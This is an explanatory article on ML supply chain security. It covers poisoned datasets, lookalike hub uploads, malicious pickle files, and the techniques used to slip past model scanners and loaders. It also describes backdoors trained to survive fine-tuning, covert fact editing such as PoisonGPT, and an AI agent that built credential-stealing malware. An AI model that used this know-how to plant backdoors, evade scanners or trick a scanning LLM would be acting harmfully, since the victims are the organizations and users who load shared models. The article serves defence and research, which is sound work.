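# Machine learning supply chain attacks on models, datasets, libraries and model hubs

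## The parts of the supply chain and how security frameworks classify attacks on them

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts while training the model on examples. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most organizations start from weights that others have trained and published. They also use datasets, software packages and computing services from others. The people, files and services behind a finished system make up its supply chain. In a supply chain attack, the attacker alters something that the victim later downloads or rents, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's own network first.

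*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and also depend on collected and scored data, third-party models, and plugins. An artifact is any file or package that passes between the parties in the supply chain, such as a set of weights or a dataset.

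### From raw data to a running service

An insurer that wants software to flag urgent claim letters might train it on thousands of its own old letters and a public dataset of business correspondence, and hire an outside firm to label each letter urgent or routine. The insurer then has to trust the dataset's publisher and the labeling firm. It may also have to trust many unknown website owners, because some publishers distribute a large dataset as a list of web addresses instead of copies of the content. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and put new content at the old addresses. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US nonprofit research organization, also lists labeling as a weak point, since someone at the labeling firm can change the labels without altering the letters. Both attacks are forms of poisoning,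 which means altering training data or weights so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

The insurer can check some of this with a cryptographic hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. If the publisher releases hashes along with the addresses, the insurer can tell whether the content it fetched matches what the publisher saw. The check does not protect the insurer if the publisher's copy was already poisoned.

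Next the insurer downloads a base model, which already handles general English, from a model hub. Hubs are public sites, such as Hugging Face, for publishing and downloading models and datasets. The download is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, often a chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads), and sometimes ordinary program code. File formats differ in what they can contain. A file in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects, can make the program loading it call functions. Safetensors files hold arrays of numbers and their descriptions, with no executable code. GGUF, common for running language models on local machines, packs the weights and metadata, which can include the chat template, into a single file.

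The developer of a base model can put anything in the model's folder on a hub, and so can someone who steals the developer's password or an insider at the hub. An outsider without access can publish a different folder under a name easily mistaken for the developer's, which is called typosquatting, and an engineer in a hurry may download it instead.

The engineers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on the insurer's own smaller dataset. They install a deep learning framework such as PyTorch and some helper packages. The installer also fetches the packages that these need to run, called dependencies, and the dependencies of those dependencies. The engineers did not choose most of the packages that end up installed. Any package's maintainer can publish an update to it, and so can anyone who steals the maintainer's credentials. The code runs with the permissions of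 the engineer who installed it, often on a machine that also holds cloud passwords and the claim letters. Pinning fixes each download to an exact version or hash instead of the latest copy under a name. This stops a later update from arriving unnoticed, but the pinned version may itself be malicious.

The insurer now has to store its own artifact. Engineers often quantize the model, which means converting its weights to less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization produces a new file with new behavior. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which a language model looked benign at full precision and harmful after a widely used conversion. The engineers then build a container image, a bundle of program, libraries and settings that runs the same way on any machine, and push it to a registry. At this stage, those able to make changes are mostly insiders, automated build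 systems and attackers who have compromised either. An attacker with write access can overwrite an image under its existing name, and the insurer's deployment system will fetch the replacement automatically.

Finally, a server program loads the model and answers requests, usually in a rented data center, on specialized chips with their own drivers and firmware. If the insurer later turns the classifier into an agent that can look up policies or send mail, the tools it calls become part of the supply chain too. A tool that runs on someone else's server is especially hard to verify, because its operator can change it at any time and the insurer has no file to hash.

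### Running code and changing behavior

The attacks along this route have two quite different effects, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Some attacks run code on the victim's computer. A malicious package does this when someone installs or imports it, and a malicious pickle file does it during deserialization, when a program rebuilds stored objects in memory. The attacker can gain the same things as in any other intrusion, such as passwords, files and a foothold in the network. The model itself may be flawless, because the attacker is using it as bait and benefits if it works well.

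Other attacks change what the model does. The file may contain only numbers, which the computer multiplies as it should, but the resulting output is harmful. The most studied form is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a signal the attacker chose. For the insurer, the trigger could be an odd phrase that makes the model classify any letter as urgent. Ordinary accuracy tests will miss the backdoor because the test set doesn't include that phrase.

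The attacks also differ in what the attacker still has to do. Code that runs when the model is loaded needs no further action, but a backdoor has no effect until the model receives the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to send it input. MITRE notes that some supply chain attacks require this kind of secondary access. It is easy to get if the model processes letters from the public, but it could be the hardest part of the attack if the model only receives a factory's internal sensor readings.

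Some attacks involve both executable code and changes to the model's behavior. A chat template is executable logic, but editing one usually affects how the model behaves. An attacker can use it to insert instructions into every conversation without changing the weights. MITRE added an entry for this in July 2026, and its revised description of unsafe artifacts now states that an attacker need not exploit a software flaw, since the runtime may support the abused function on purpose. Agents also combine the two, because when a model can run commands, its bad output can become executed code.

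### Bills of materials

The insurer needs a record of everything described so far so that it can check whether it uses a particular component. This record is called a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a system and where they came from. Two formats for software bills of materials now also cover machine learning.

CycloneDX, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), added its machine learning format, ML-BOM, in version 1.5 in 2023. It lists a model like any other component, with a name, version, supplier, license and hashes, and attaches a model card. The card has fields for the learning approach, task, architecture, training datasets, inputs and outputs, performance measurements, intended uses, known limitations, and ethical and fairness considerations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added an AI profile and a companion dataset profile in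 version 3.0 in 2024. The AI profile has many of the same fields and adds others for hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), data preprocessing, energy consumption, degree of autonomy, safety risk assessment and the use of sensitive personal information. SPDX records origins as links between entries, so a model's entry can link to the datasets used to train and test it.

An entry for the insurer's base model, in CycloneDX's notation and with invented names and a shortened hash, might look like this:

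```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "group": "larkfield",
  "name": "letters-base",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41b" }
  ],
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "architectureFamily": "transformer",
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "public-letters-v3" } ]
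    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the engineer had downloaded the model from an account called "larkfeild". The group field would contain the misspelling and the hash would differ from the original model's, but every other line could be identical and the entry would still be valid. The hash would match the downloaded file on disk, because it identifies the file's bytes regardless of whether they are safe. The supplier chooses what to declare in the rest of the entry, and a supplier who poisoned the training data is unlikely to disclose it.

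A bill of materials is more useful for ordinary packages than for model weights. A security team can look up each package's name and version in databases of known vulnerabilities, and it can read the source if the code is open. Vassilev and colleagues observe that organizations may be unable to audit a model's weights for planted flaws in the way they can often audit open-source software. For models, a bill of materials is therefore most useful once someone reports that a particular file is malicious, because the team can then use the file's hash to find every system that contains it. MITRE recommends that developers also sign these lists cryptographically, which protects them from later tampering but does not make them more accurate.

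### Five ways to classify the attacks

Security frameworks name these attacks so that different teams can share information about them. The frameworks divide the attacks into categories differently because they were written for different readers.

The oldest of the five here comes from Microsoft and Harvard. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, wrote for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, and listed eleven kinds of intentional attack. Four of them concern suppliers:

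- A malicious provider recovers the customer's training data from the model (entry 8).
- An attacker compromises models that others download for reuse (entry 9).
- A malicious provider, to whom the customer has outsourced some or all of the training, plants a backdoor (entry 10).
- An attacker exploits a conventional bug, such as a buffer overflow, in software on which the system depends (entry 11).

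For each entry, they record whether the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker breaks traditional rules of access. Their example for entry 9 is the Model Zoo of Caffe, an early deep learning framework. One model there did not match its published hash, and 22 had no hash at all. They read the mismatch as a sign of tampering, though a developer who updated the file but not the hash would cause the same mismatch. They also ask whether a repository that fails to check its models has breached a duty of care, and whether a developer who used a tampered model is liable to customers.

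Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* still follows the structure of this list, as does the guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) for ranking AI security bugs. That guide now also refers readers to a newer severity classification from Microsoft's security response center. A separate Microsoft taxonomy from 2025 covers agents.

NIST's scheme is much narrower. Vassilev and colleagues accept that tampered packages and insecure servers matter, but they focus on attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Their index therefore lists only model poisoning (NISTAML.051) under the code for supply chain attacks, NISTAML.05. Data poisoning appears in the supply chain chapter but is coded under availability and integrity, so a search by supply chain code alone can miss it. The edition dates from March 2025. In June 2025, NIST reported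 an error on the page that contains much of the index and left the correction to a future revision.

The sixth entry in OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, a draft list from 2023, is AI supply chain attacks (ML06:2023). It covers packages, model hubs, data management platforms and the software that teams use to test and deploy models. Poisoned data, poisoned models and attacks through transfer learning (reusing a model trained for one task on another) have separate entries, so the categories overlap. The 2025 edition of OWASP's separate top ten for large language model applications has one entry for the supply chain and another for data and model poisoning.

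Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a risk map organized around how an AI system is built. Model source tampering covers changes to a model's code, dependencies or weights by a supplier or an insider. The map treats data poisoning as a separate risk, along with model deployment tampering, which affects the components that serve the model. It shows where each risk enters, where it becomes visible and where it can be reduced, and it divides the controls between organizations that create models and those that use them. In October 2025 Google extended the framework to agents and gave the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

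MITRE's catalogue is the most detailed and classifies attacks by what the attacker does. Its technique AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise, has six sub-techniques in the July 2026 release, each with a maturity rating. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is rated Feasible if it worked in research, Demonstrated if it worked in a red-team exercise (an authorized mock attack) or on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker used it in an incident.

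| Sub-technique of AML.T0010 | What the attacker tampers with | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips and devices that run models | Feasible |
| AI Software | Frameworks, packages, their dependencies, notebooks, configuration files | Realized |
| Data | Public datasets, or the labels of private ones | Realized |
| Model | Published models that others load or fine-tune | Realized |
| Container Registry | Stored images, overwritten under an existing name | Demonstrated |
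| AI Agent Tool | Tools that agents call | Realized |

For agent tools, MITRE cites a server that stole users' private data. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

These ratings grade the best available evidence for an entry, not how often an attack happens. They also depend on how broadly MITRE defines the entry. "Model" is rated Realized, but it covers both malware in a model file and manipulated weights. Under the more specific entries, embedding malware in a model is Realized, while poisoning a model's weights is only Demonstrated. MITRE also rates full compromise of a machine through a malicious model or dataset as only Feasible, which is hard to reconcile with the Realized rating for embedded malware unless "full" compromise means something much narrower.

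In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109, Realized), the attacker publishes a legitimate component, lets people adopt it, and then pushes a malicious update. This works because users inspect a dependency most closely when they first choose it. A related entry, AML.T0111, covers building a credible history of downloads and contributions beforehand.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, a page in a related database, refers to separate techniques for publishing poisoned models, datasets and agent tools, but the July 2026 ATLAS release has one technique for all three, AML.T0115. An incident report that cites an ATLAS code should therefore also give the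 release.

### One backdoored model in five schemes

In the misspelled account example, an attacker copies a popular base model, trains a backdoor into its weights, saves them as safetensors so that loading them runs no code, and uploads the result as "larkfeild/letters-base". The insurer's engineer downloads it by mistake and fine-tunes it. Researchers have shown that some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Months later, letters that contain an odd phrase start moving ahead of others in the queue.

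| Scheme | The backdoored weights | The lookalike upload |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Entry 10, backdoor | Entry 9, supply chain, loosely |
| SAIF | Model source tampering | Model source tampering |
| OWASP | ML10:2023, model poisoning; arguably ML07:2023, transfer learning attack | ML06:2023 |
| Vassilev and colleagues | NISTAML.051, model poisoning; NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning | No entry |
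| MITRE | AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | AML.T0115.001, publishing a poisoned model, then AML.T0010.003 |

The 2019 list fits this attack worst. Entry 10 covers attacks by someone the customer hired to do the training, but the insurer hired nobody. Entry 9 covers tampering with a model people already used, and here the genuine model is untouched. The list also classifies both entries as access violations, although this attacker opened an account and uploaded a file, as anyone may do on the hub. The legal questions attached to entry 9 still apply.

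NIST's scheme classifies attacks on a model's weights precisely but has no category for deceptive account names. This doesn't matter to a researcher comparing ways to find backdoors, since the methods work the same whatever the account is called, but it matters to the insurer because the easiest defense was to check who published the file. ATLAS mentions deceptive names under AI Software, but not in its description of the Model sub-technique.

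If the attacker had instead left the weights alone and hidden a password stealer in a pickle file, the attack would fall outside NIST's scope, and the ATLAS entry for the file would change from poisoning to embedded malware, with a higher rating. The upload would still fall under ML06:2023 in OWASP's list and under model source tampering in SAIF. Those broad headings suit a team deciding which suppliers to review and who should review them, but they are too coarse for an investigator who has to know whether to replace the passwords or the model.

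## Code that runs when a model is loaded

An attacker who hides a password stealer in a model file needs something on the victim's machine to start it. With pickle, the loading software starts it, because a pickle file is a small program that runs when the file is loaded. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the interpreter that runs this program, called the pickle machine. It reads one instruction at a time and keeps its working values on a stack, where instructions add values to the top or remove them. Most instructions build ordinary values such as numbers, text and lists, but a few import or call functions.

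Five instructions are enough to make a file print a word when someone loads it:

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name `print` | Fetches Python's print function | print |
| BINUNICODE, with the text "hello" | Pushes the text | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes off both items and calls the function, so "hello" appears on the screen | the function's empty result |
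| STOP | Hands the top item to the program that loaded the file | nothing |

An attacker follows the same steps with a function that runs system commands.

Pickle allows such calls because Python can't rebuild every object from plain values. A class can specify a function that restores its objects, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. A machine learning library might use this to read a model's weights from a second file. The pickle machine can't distinguish this call from a malicious one. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) recounts that researchers have warned about the problem since 2011 and that PyTorch still chose pickle as its model format in 2018.

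The pickle format is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New projects seem to be moving away from pickle, but the old files are still on Hugging Face.

### Malicious models and flagged models

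In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. At least one opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. In February 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, described two more models and named the technique "nullifAI". The attackers had compressed the files with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, a change that Hive Security lists as a way to evade the scanner PickleScan. They had also put the malicious call at the start of a pickle program that later fails with an error. The pickle machine executes instructions as it reads them, so the call ran before the loader reported the error.

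JFrog's case of 24 November 2026 used Python scripts in the repository instead of pickle. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" model, built by an AI agent, whose files stole credentials and sent them out through Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's machine and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

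Confirmed cases like these are rare. One study, "Models Are Codes", monitored more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. Flagged files are much more common, because scanners flag anything that could be dangerous and someone must then check what the file does. Of 8,859 recent files with a Hugging Face pickle scan result, Qin and colleagues counted 2,998 labeled "caution" and 21 labeled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models. These versions use `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object and that attackers also use.

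Even research datasets contain harmless models labeled as malicious. Kellas and colleagues tested their defense on 84 supposedly malicious models, but Qin and colleagues later ran one of them in a sandbox and found it harmless.

### How scanners decide

A model scanner usually reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them and checks each imported function against a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, uses a denylist of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, accepts only functions on an allowlist. PickleScan uses both kinds of list, and Hugging Face runs a version of it on uploads. When a function is on neither list, Hugging Face shows its name to the user, who has to decide whether it belongs in the file.

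Hugging Face also uses Guardian, Protect AI's closed-source scanner. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports tests in which Guardian passed malicious files that called functions from little-known packages, and attributes this to gaps in Guardian's denylist.

Qin and colleagues ran the three open tools on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
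|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out seven malicious files that none of the three scanners could open.

A denylist misses attacks because many ordinary functions call a dangerous one. For example, blocking Python's `eval`, which executes text as code, doesn't block a library function that passes its argument to `eval`. An allowlist tends to block safe models, because real models need functions from many libraries that keep changing. Fickling's default list accepts little beyond a few built-in types, so it rejects almost every real model. Leaving the decision to users doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues point out that people stop reading warnings after enough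 false ones, and that many dangerous functions have harmless-looking names.

### Bypassing denylists and allowlists

Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak to map these gaps systematically. Machine learning libraries accept compressed files, archives and archives inside archives, and unpack them before loading, so a pickle program can sit inside any of them. The researchers found 22 such loading paths in five sets of libraries, including PyTorch, NumPy and Keras, and placed an easily recognized malicious call at the end of each. PickleScan, ModelScan and the two scanning services on Hugging Face all missed the call on 19 of the 22 paths. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a malformed file that the library still loads, and seven of these worked against all four scanners.

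They next searched for functions missing from the denylists. They analyzed Python's standard library and three common packages for functions that pass their arguments on to something dangerous, then had a language model write and repair test attacks. This produced 104 usable functions, and manual work raised the total to 133. About half can run arbitrary code, and most of the others can read or write files. Even the best scanner, Protect AI's, let 89% of the functions through.

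Keras patched a loading path and Protect AI updated its scanner, but some software makers were slow to close the paths or declined to. The TorchServe team said its path was an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in its NeMo toolkit but postponed a decision on another for a year because closing it would have made the software unusable.

The 89% figure applies to denylists. When Pradhan and colleagues later tested 57 of PickleCloak's published examples, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, but Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader caught all 57. The restricted loader, the default since PyTorch 2.6, runs only functions on a short allowlist. However, Kellas and colleagues found that it would refuse at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled. Some libraries switch it off to keep their models working.

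Pradhan and colleagues' ShadowPickle attack also targets allowlists, which identify functions by name. In the strongest of its three variants, the attacker changes the code behind a permitted name on the victim's computer, and the restricted loader then runs the altered code as if it were the original. The other two variants call functions from an extra package or from a file shipped with the model.

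The strongest variant's reported evasion rate of 63% is an average over five open tools, each tested on 1,000 infected models. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the models, and the restricted loader caught 39. ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors its requests to the operating system, caught 821. Fickling caught all 1,000 but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. The five closed-source scanners on Hugging Face all missed an uploaded example.

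The results for "four model hubs" are weaker than they sound because only Hugging Face scanned the files. OpenCSG's scanner did not run on them, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

The bypass of PyTorch's loader also works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package. An attacker who achieves that can often run code during the installation and has little need for a model. The advantage of using one is probably concealment, because the package contains only an altered module while the harmful commands are in the model file. Model pages sometimes ask users to install packages. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 installation lists in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. They propose that loaders check the Python environment for tampering.

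### PickleBall and DITTO

PickleBall, the defense by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to determine which classes and functions a harmless model from that library could need, and permits only those during loading. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses it. A harmless model can therefore load even if it contains leftover training records that the allowlist doesn't cover.

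It blocked all 84 models in the malicious set and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 20.2%. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 of the harmless models. The extra checks added less than half a millisecond to a typical load, so the main drawback is that some harmless models are refused. Of the 51 refused, 36 came from the current YOLO library. Five of the 16 libraries also needed manual edits to their source code before the analysis worked.

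Most of the malicious models came from earlier scanning studies, and their makers were not trying to defeat PickleBall. An attacker might combine functions that PickleBall permits into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, is a scanner that examines how a file uses a function. It finds the pickle program with the machine learning library's own loader, which removes the mismatch that PickleCloak exploits. It then simulates the instructions and records risky calls without executing them. After discarding routine steps, it uses a language model to assess whether the remaining calls fit the normal rebuilding of a model. For a YOLO file, DITTO records `getattr` fetching a method from one of the model's layers and reports the file as probably harmless.

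DITTO detected every malicious file among the 1,051 described above and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that false alarm rate, scanning the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in recent popular repositories would produce roughly 70 false alarms, which one person could check. DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a quarter of a second or less.

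DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also add text to the pickle file instructing the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

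### What safetensors protects

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 so that loading weights would not involve running a program at all. A safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of a header. The header, written as plain text, gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the raw numbers. A header for one small array could look like this:

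```json
{
  "layer1.weight": {
    "dtype": "F32",
    "shape": [2, 3],
    "data_offsets": [0, 24]
  }
}
```

The array has two rows of three numbers, each four bytes long, so it fills bytes 0 to 24. The format doesn't allow gaps between arrays, which makes it harder to hide a second file inside the first. The format also can't store arbitrary Python objects, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else.

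Safetensors doesn't detect backdoors in a model's weights, and it protects only the file that stores them. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version in the same folder, where a program may still load it. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offered both formats. People who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings. Other formats that don't use pickle also have weak points. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five GGUF files with malicious chat templates, and the ShadowLogic technique alters a model's stored computation graph.

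### Keras layers and repository scripts

Keras, a popular deep learning library, lets developers add a Lambda layer, a step in the model that runs any Python function they choose. Saving the model can store the function's compiled code in the file, so anyone who loads the model gets that code along with the weights. Keras now has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks such code from loading.

Security advisories from 2025 describe several ways around Keras's safe mode. In one (CVE-2025-1550), an attacker could use a model's configuration to make Keras import and call arbitrary Python functions. Version 3.9 restricted this, but attackers could still misuse functions inside Keras itself until version 3.11 (CVE-2025-8747). Safe mode also had no effect on files in the older H5 format until version 3.11.3 (CVE-2025-9905).

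Hugging Face's Transformers library has a similar setting for Python scripts in a model's repository. Developers add these scripts when the library doesn't include their model's structure, and an `auto_map` entry in the configuration file specifies which script to use. The library is supposed to run it only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The fake Llama model of November 2026 worked this way, and its stealer ran before the library read any weights.

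Two disclosures in 2026 showed that leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not always stop a model from running code. In June, researchers at Pluto reported a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model bypass the setting, potentially exposing cloud credentials (Underhill, 2026, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*). Tech Jacks Solutions advises upgrading Transformers to version 5.3.0 or later. In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about 200,000 installations a day. These flaws bypassed the same safeguard when the library loaded custom pipelines, which are repository scripts that control how a model runs. Loading unfamiliar models on an isolated machine without credentials would limit the damage from such flaws, including undiscovered ones.

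Hugging Face's datasets library once ran loading scripts from dataset repositories, and "Models Are Codes" found nine malicious scripts. The company first put these scripts behind the same setting, then went further and removed support for them in July 2025. However, trackr.live classes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as an attack through dataset processing.

### Flagged models in public code

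Warnings on a hub help only if developers act on them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in 5,040 repositories. The most frequently referenced was one of Hugging Face's own test models, and the most referenced model not made for testing was a sentiment classifier that appeared in 449 repositories.

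These figures measure exposure to flagged models, and many of those models may be harmless. Ultralytics/YOLO11, for instance, is on the list, but Qin and colleagues examined it and judged it benign. A program may also name a model in its source file without ever loading it.

To see how developers use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how the model's name is passed through the code, then extracted the most frequent structures. None of these checked the model's hash or origin. When the code tested a condition before loading, it was usually to decide which model to use or whether a copy was already on disk. The method favors frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that check a model's hash or origin.

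The researchers also identified 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 48 of these, the developer had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=True`. The total of 553 is probably too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes calls that don't mention a safety setting. PyTorch's restricted loader and Keras's safe mode are now on by default and protect some of those calls. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning models, but its libraries don't require it.

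## Harmful behavior hidden in weights, model graphs, templates and training data

A safetensors file can pass every scan for dangerous calls and still contain a model that gives the answers an attacker wants. The attacker can hide this behavior in the weights, the computation graph, the chat template, or the data someone else will use to train a model.

### Backdoors trained to survive fine-tuning

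A backdoor in a base model has to survive the victim's fine-tuning, which changes the weights using data that doesn't reinforce the model's response to the trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed how an attacker can prepare for this by searching for weights that let the model learn the victim's task well and still respond to the trigger after fine-tuning.

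Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce an error score called the loss. Two losses matter here. The poisoning loss, L_P, is high when the model ignores the trigger, and the fine-tuning loss, L_FT, is high when the model does badly at the victim's task. Each loss has a gradient, written ∇, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step that helps the victim's task damages the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimizes

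$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the strength of the second term. That term is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they conflict, so the attacker ends up with weights that the victim's first steps leave alone or even push further toward the backdoor. An attacker who lacks the victim's data can estimate L_FT from a similar public dataset.

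Kurita and colleagues also chose rare triggers such as "cf". A language model stores a list of numbers for each word. The researchers replaced the list for "cf" with the average of the lists for ten words typical of the answer they wanted. Fine-tuning barely changes this list because "cf" rarely appears in the victim's data.

In one test on BERT, an early language model, the attacker prepared the weights with one set of film reviews and the victim fine-tuned them on another. The trigger then turned every negative review positive, while accuracy on normal reviews was 92.2%, against 92.9% for a clean model. A simpler poisoning method flipped only 14.5% of negative reviews and lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The attack was less effective on spam, where the best version that kept normal performance flipped 58% of messages. Fine-tuning in larger steps weakened the backdoor. In a test where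 the attacker knew the victim's dataset, it cut the flip rate for reviews from 100% to 65% but lowered accuracy by about two points.

Newer tests on large language models suggest that most backdoors fade with further fine-tuning, but that attackers can slow this. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. The paper's own attack, P-Trojan, chooses trigger words that align the backdoor's gradient with the normal task's gradient. It stayed effective when the victim fine-tuned the model on different tasks, and techniques that keep a model from forgetting old skills helped preserve the backdoor.

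*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether backdoors survive in coding agents that the victim fine-tunes on examples and then trains with rewards for completed tasks. Its attack refines an already backdoored model with a small set of extra weights so that later training interferes less with the backdoor, which makes the agent issue a malicious tool call. Fine-tuning alone is a poor defense because a victim who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it removed the backdoor.

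Kurita and colleagues proposed searching for triggers by inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample sentences and looking for rare words that change the model's classification of almost all of them. This exposed the triggers in the film review model, but the results were less clear for spam, and the method would miss a trigger made of several words. There may be no general test for backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can edit weights in ways that no practical computation can distinguish from clean ones.

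### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it. Their attack, *PoisonGPT*, used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an algorithm that rewrites a single association by adjusting the weights directly. It needed no secret trigger or poisoned training data. They gave ROME the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer "Yuri Gagarin". The model still answered other questions as before.

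Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the resulting model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, they disclosed on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that it would spread a falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two made the experiment public.

The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that a hub could not screen out such models with benchmarks. They are probably right, but this test is weak evidence because nobody would expect a toxicity benchmark to detect a change to the history of spaceflight. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a hub doesn't know which of millions of facts to ask about.

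An engineer who checked the publisher's name, or compared the file's hash with EleutherAI's, would have avoided this model. Neither check would catch an edit made by the original developer. Retraining the model from its published data and code wouldn't show whether it had been edited either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software produces different weights each time, and that the cost is often prohibitive. Mithril was building a product to certify how a model was trained, so it had a commercial interest in the demonstration.

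### Trigger tests built into the model graph

A model also needs a computation graph, which describes the calculations to perform with its weights. Formats such as ONNX, which developers use to move models between frameworks, store this graph in the model file. The graph can compare values and select between results, so it can test for a trigger without calling the operating system.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier with an extra path from the input picture to a late layer. Fixed calculations on this path measure white and black pixels separately, then multiply the two results. The product is large only where both colors occur close together, as in a small checkerboard. The path therefore adds almost nothing to the late layer for an ordinary picture, but adds numbers large enough to override the classification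 when the picture contains a checkerboard.

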